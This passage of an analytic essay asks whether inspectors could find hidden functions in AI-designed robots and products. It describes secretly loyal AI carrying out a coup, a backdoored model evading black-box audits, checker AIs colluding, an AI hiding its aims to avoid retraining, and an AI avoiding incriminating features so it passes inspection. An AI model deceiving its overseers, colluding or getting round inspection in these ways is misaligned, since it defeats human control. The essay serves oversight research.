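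Wentworth tested his own air conditioner with a second hose he built out of cardboard. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outside by at least half, while Christiano expected 33% to 43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports an increase of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either had predicted. But the room was 7.3°C cooler than the outside even with the machine off, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door. Using that as the baseline, Wentworth calculated that with the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he chose it after seeing the data.

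An engineer who had worked on other consumer products objected that the one-hose unit had cooled the room to about 19°C on a hot day, which is all most buyers want. Companies also sell two-hose units to anyone willing to pay more, and a design that looks better on paper can fail because its box is too big or its price too high. Wentworth answered that a hose costs at most $20, against $300 to $500 for the machine, and that buyers would pay for it if they understood the problem. He also admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

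The engineer's point defends the air conditioner well, but it doesn't apply to hidden functions, because a robot can do everything its buyer wants and still contain one. The story is more useful for showing how checks can fail. A rating, a review and Wentworth's own experiment all measured something slightly different from what mattered, even though nobody had designed the machine to fool them. A designer can also set out to fool a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their software. But a government would presumably put far more effort into checking a fleet of robots than a shopper puts into choosing an air conditioner.

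People in the industry also knew about the flaw. Comments on the official rating suggest that manufacturers doubted that one-hose units could stay on the market if the rating fully counted the leak. If an AI had designed the product, there might have been no one to ask who knew about the flaw.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the inspector knows what to measure. An engineer can write the requirement for an off-switch in one line, then test or prove that the switch meets it. But nobody knows how to specify a buildout that leaves people in control, so an inspector has to pick measurable substitutes and could choose badly.

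### When the hidden aim is a person's

A hidden function could also serve a person's aims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how someone might use secretly loyal AI to seize power. Such an AI appears to serve its users or the law but covertly works for one person or group. In the paper's example, the head of an AI company replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor. Eventually the company's AI designs military robots, which pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

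The armed forces would examine such robots before buying them, but Forethought thinks this could be too late. By then the company's internal systems might already be loyal to its head and could work hard to pass the tests. If the company were far ahead of its rivals, it might also be the main supplier and the only organisation able to vet its products. Forethought said in April 2025 that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent AI system would still be very difficult. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, though detection methods should improve too.

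An inspector reading a robot's code might find the same hidden function whether it served a company's head or a misaligned AI. The two cases differ in who could reveal the secret. People confess and leave emails behind, as they did at Volkswagen, but here the company's head may be the only person who knows. That person might also be mistaken about the AI's loyalty. Forethought notes that the AI might pretend to be loyal, help with the coup and then take power itself.

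A misaligned AI would have much the same opportunities as a human insider. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists both among possible attackers, each with direct access to the data and systems used for training. An insider who is caught faces prosecution, while an AI faces retraining, modification or decommissioning. The threat of prosecution deters many people, but it is much less clear how the threat of retraining would affect an AI. The threat might give the AI another reason to hide its aims.

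*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how hard a secret loyalty is to find. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open language model to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views, even violently, when doing so would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, in at most 2.5% of similar ones without the trigger, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

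Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by talking to the models, using five techniques and 30 answers per technique for each model. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did those who knew the condition that triggered it. Auditors who knew which politician it favoured did better, but their best result on the three main models was 17%, or five answers out of 30. Searching the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out the harmful examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

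The audited models were fairly small chatbots, not designers of robots, and the auditors saw only their answers. An inspector with access to a model's internals might do better. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one leading model in actual use systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour resembles a loyalty, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone intended it.

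### How long people would keep their leverage

People don't have to find a hidden function before it activates if they can still stop the machines afterward. There are reasons to think they could, at least for some time.

An AI that took control of a large fleet of robots too early could then lose it to wear, because machines break and people currently make and deliver most of the parts. Suppose the fleet's owners cut off its supplies and 5% of the remaining robots failed each month. About 54% would still work after a year and 16% after three years. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and replacement chips.

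An AI that still depended on people could wait until it no longer did. Building factories for spare parts, and robots to run them, would gradually remove that dependence, and the owners would welcome this because it saves money. The wait might be short. Christiano, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about checking, guesses that it would take less than a year to go from AI that is involved only in research to robots everywhere under AI control. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI takeover could be abrupt and leave little opportunity for resistance.

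Self-sufficiency is hard to hide. Without reading any code, an inspector can find out which parts, materials and repairs a group of factories still buys from outside. A fall in the share bought outside would give a rough idea of how much longer outsiders could stop the machines by refusing to supply them. It would not reveal the AI's intentions, since an honest company would also like to make its own parts. A government could also require that some essential item, such as a replacement part that wears out quickly, keep coming from an unrelated supplier. This would make the buildout less efficient, and the companies involved would probably lobby against it.

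Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, also limits how many machines one designer could control. With three independent suppliers of equal size, a dishonest designer at one of them would control a third of the machines. However, Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so a third might be enough for a takeover. For the limit to hold, the suppliers would also have to use different AIs for their designs.

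Yudkowsky doubts that AIs with different goals would keep each other in check. In one of his examples, an AI hides something in its design that would benefit both itself and the AI that checks the design. The checker understands this offer and approves the design without people understanding what was offered. He assumes the checker is superhuman, so the example is a weaker objection to using varied suppliers now than to relying on them indefinitely.

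A larger buildout could also make the AI more likely to be caught, because each additional product with a hidden function gives someone another chance to find one. If 200 designs each had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one exposure would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Inspectors could then search everything else by the same designer, with a much better idea of what to look for. The number of products would not help inspectors if every design used the same trick and nobody recognised it.

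A discovery doesn't always lead to a wider search. Volkswagen at first admitted cheating only with its smaller engines, and the Polish hackers' findings drew little official attention until they were public. In the experiment with the loyal chatbots, knowing who benefited helped the auditors but knowing the trigger did not, which suggests that some discoveries help more than others. Even after a successful search, owners might have to replace chips that came from the same factories, and an AI that noticed the search might act before the replacements were finished.

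Governments would probably react more strongly to a suspected takeover than to cheating on emissions. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how effectively governments would respond. He also argues that training rewards AI systems for showing what they can do, so people should see somewhat weaker abilities before the most dangerous ones. If he is right, people might catch a few clumsy attempts at hidden functions before any AI became good enough to hide them throughout an economy. Those attempts would be a valuable warning, though people could mistake them for bugs.

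### How much a suspicious find should count

An inspector who finds something odd has to decide how worried to be. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out:

odds after the find = odds before × (share of compromised products with the feature ÷ share of ordinary products with it).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of products have been prepared for a takeover, so the odds that a given product is compromised in this way are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 30% of ordinary products and 60% of compromised ones have an undocumented remote-access function. Finding such a function in a product doubles the odds of compromise to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

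A function that recognises an inspection and has no commercial use is much stronger evidence. If 0.1% of ordinary products and 20% of compromised ones have such a function, finding one raises the odds that a product is compromised 200-fold.

| Feature | Ordinary products | Compromised products | Chance of compromise if found | Chance if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented remote access | 30% | 60% | 2% | 0.6% |
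| Recognises inspection, no commercial use | 0.1% | 20% | 67% | 0.8% |

The last column is for a search that would have found the feature if it were there. Even a clean result from such a search only slightly lowers the chance that the product is compromised, because most compromised products in this example don't recognise inspections.

The 67% depends heavily on how rare such functions are in ordinary products, which nobody seems to have measured. If 1% of ordinary products had them instead of 0.1%, the chance of compromise would be only 17%. An inspector also has to be sure that the function has no commercial use. Volkswagen's software recognised a test and was deceptive, but its purpose was to sell cars. The function's behaviour during an inspection can help distinguish fraud from preparation for a takeover. If it makes the product look cleaner or faster, fraud is more likely, but it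 is hard to see how a company would profit from an off-switch that works only during inspections.

Several weak findings don't necessarily amount to strong evidence. If each finding were independent, undocumented remote access in seven products would multiply the odds of compromise by 2^7, or 128, and raise the probability to 56%. But if the manufacturer uses the same communications module in all seven, the findings reflect a single decision, and the inspector should still only double the odds.

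A capable AI could do the same calculation and avoid any function that would look incriminating. It might need only the remote access that many honest products have and a copy of the key. Even the most thorough inspection would then find only the weaker kind of evidence. An owner can still act on a 2% chance of a takeover. If blocking remote access would reliably prevent the damage, it is worth doing whenever it costs less than 2% of the damage a takeover would cause. The risk may not justify losing remote repairs for a warehouse robot, but it almost certainly does for a power station or an armed drone.
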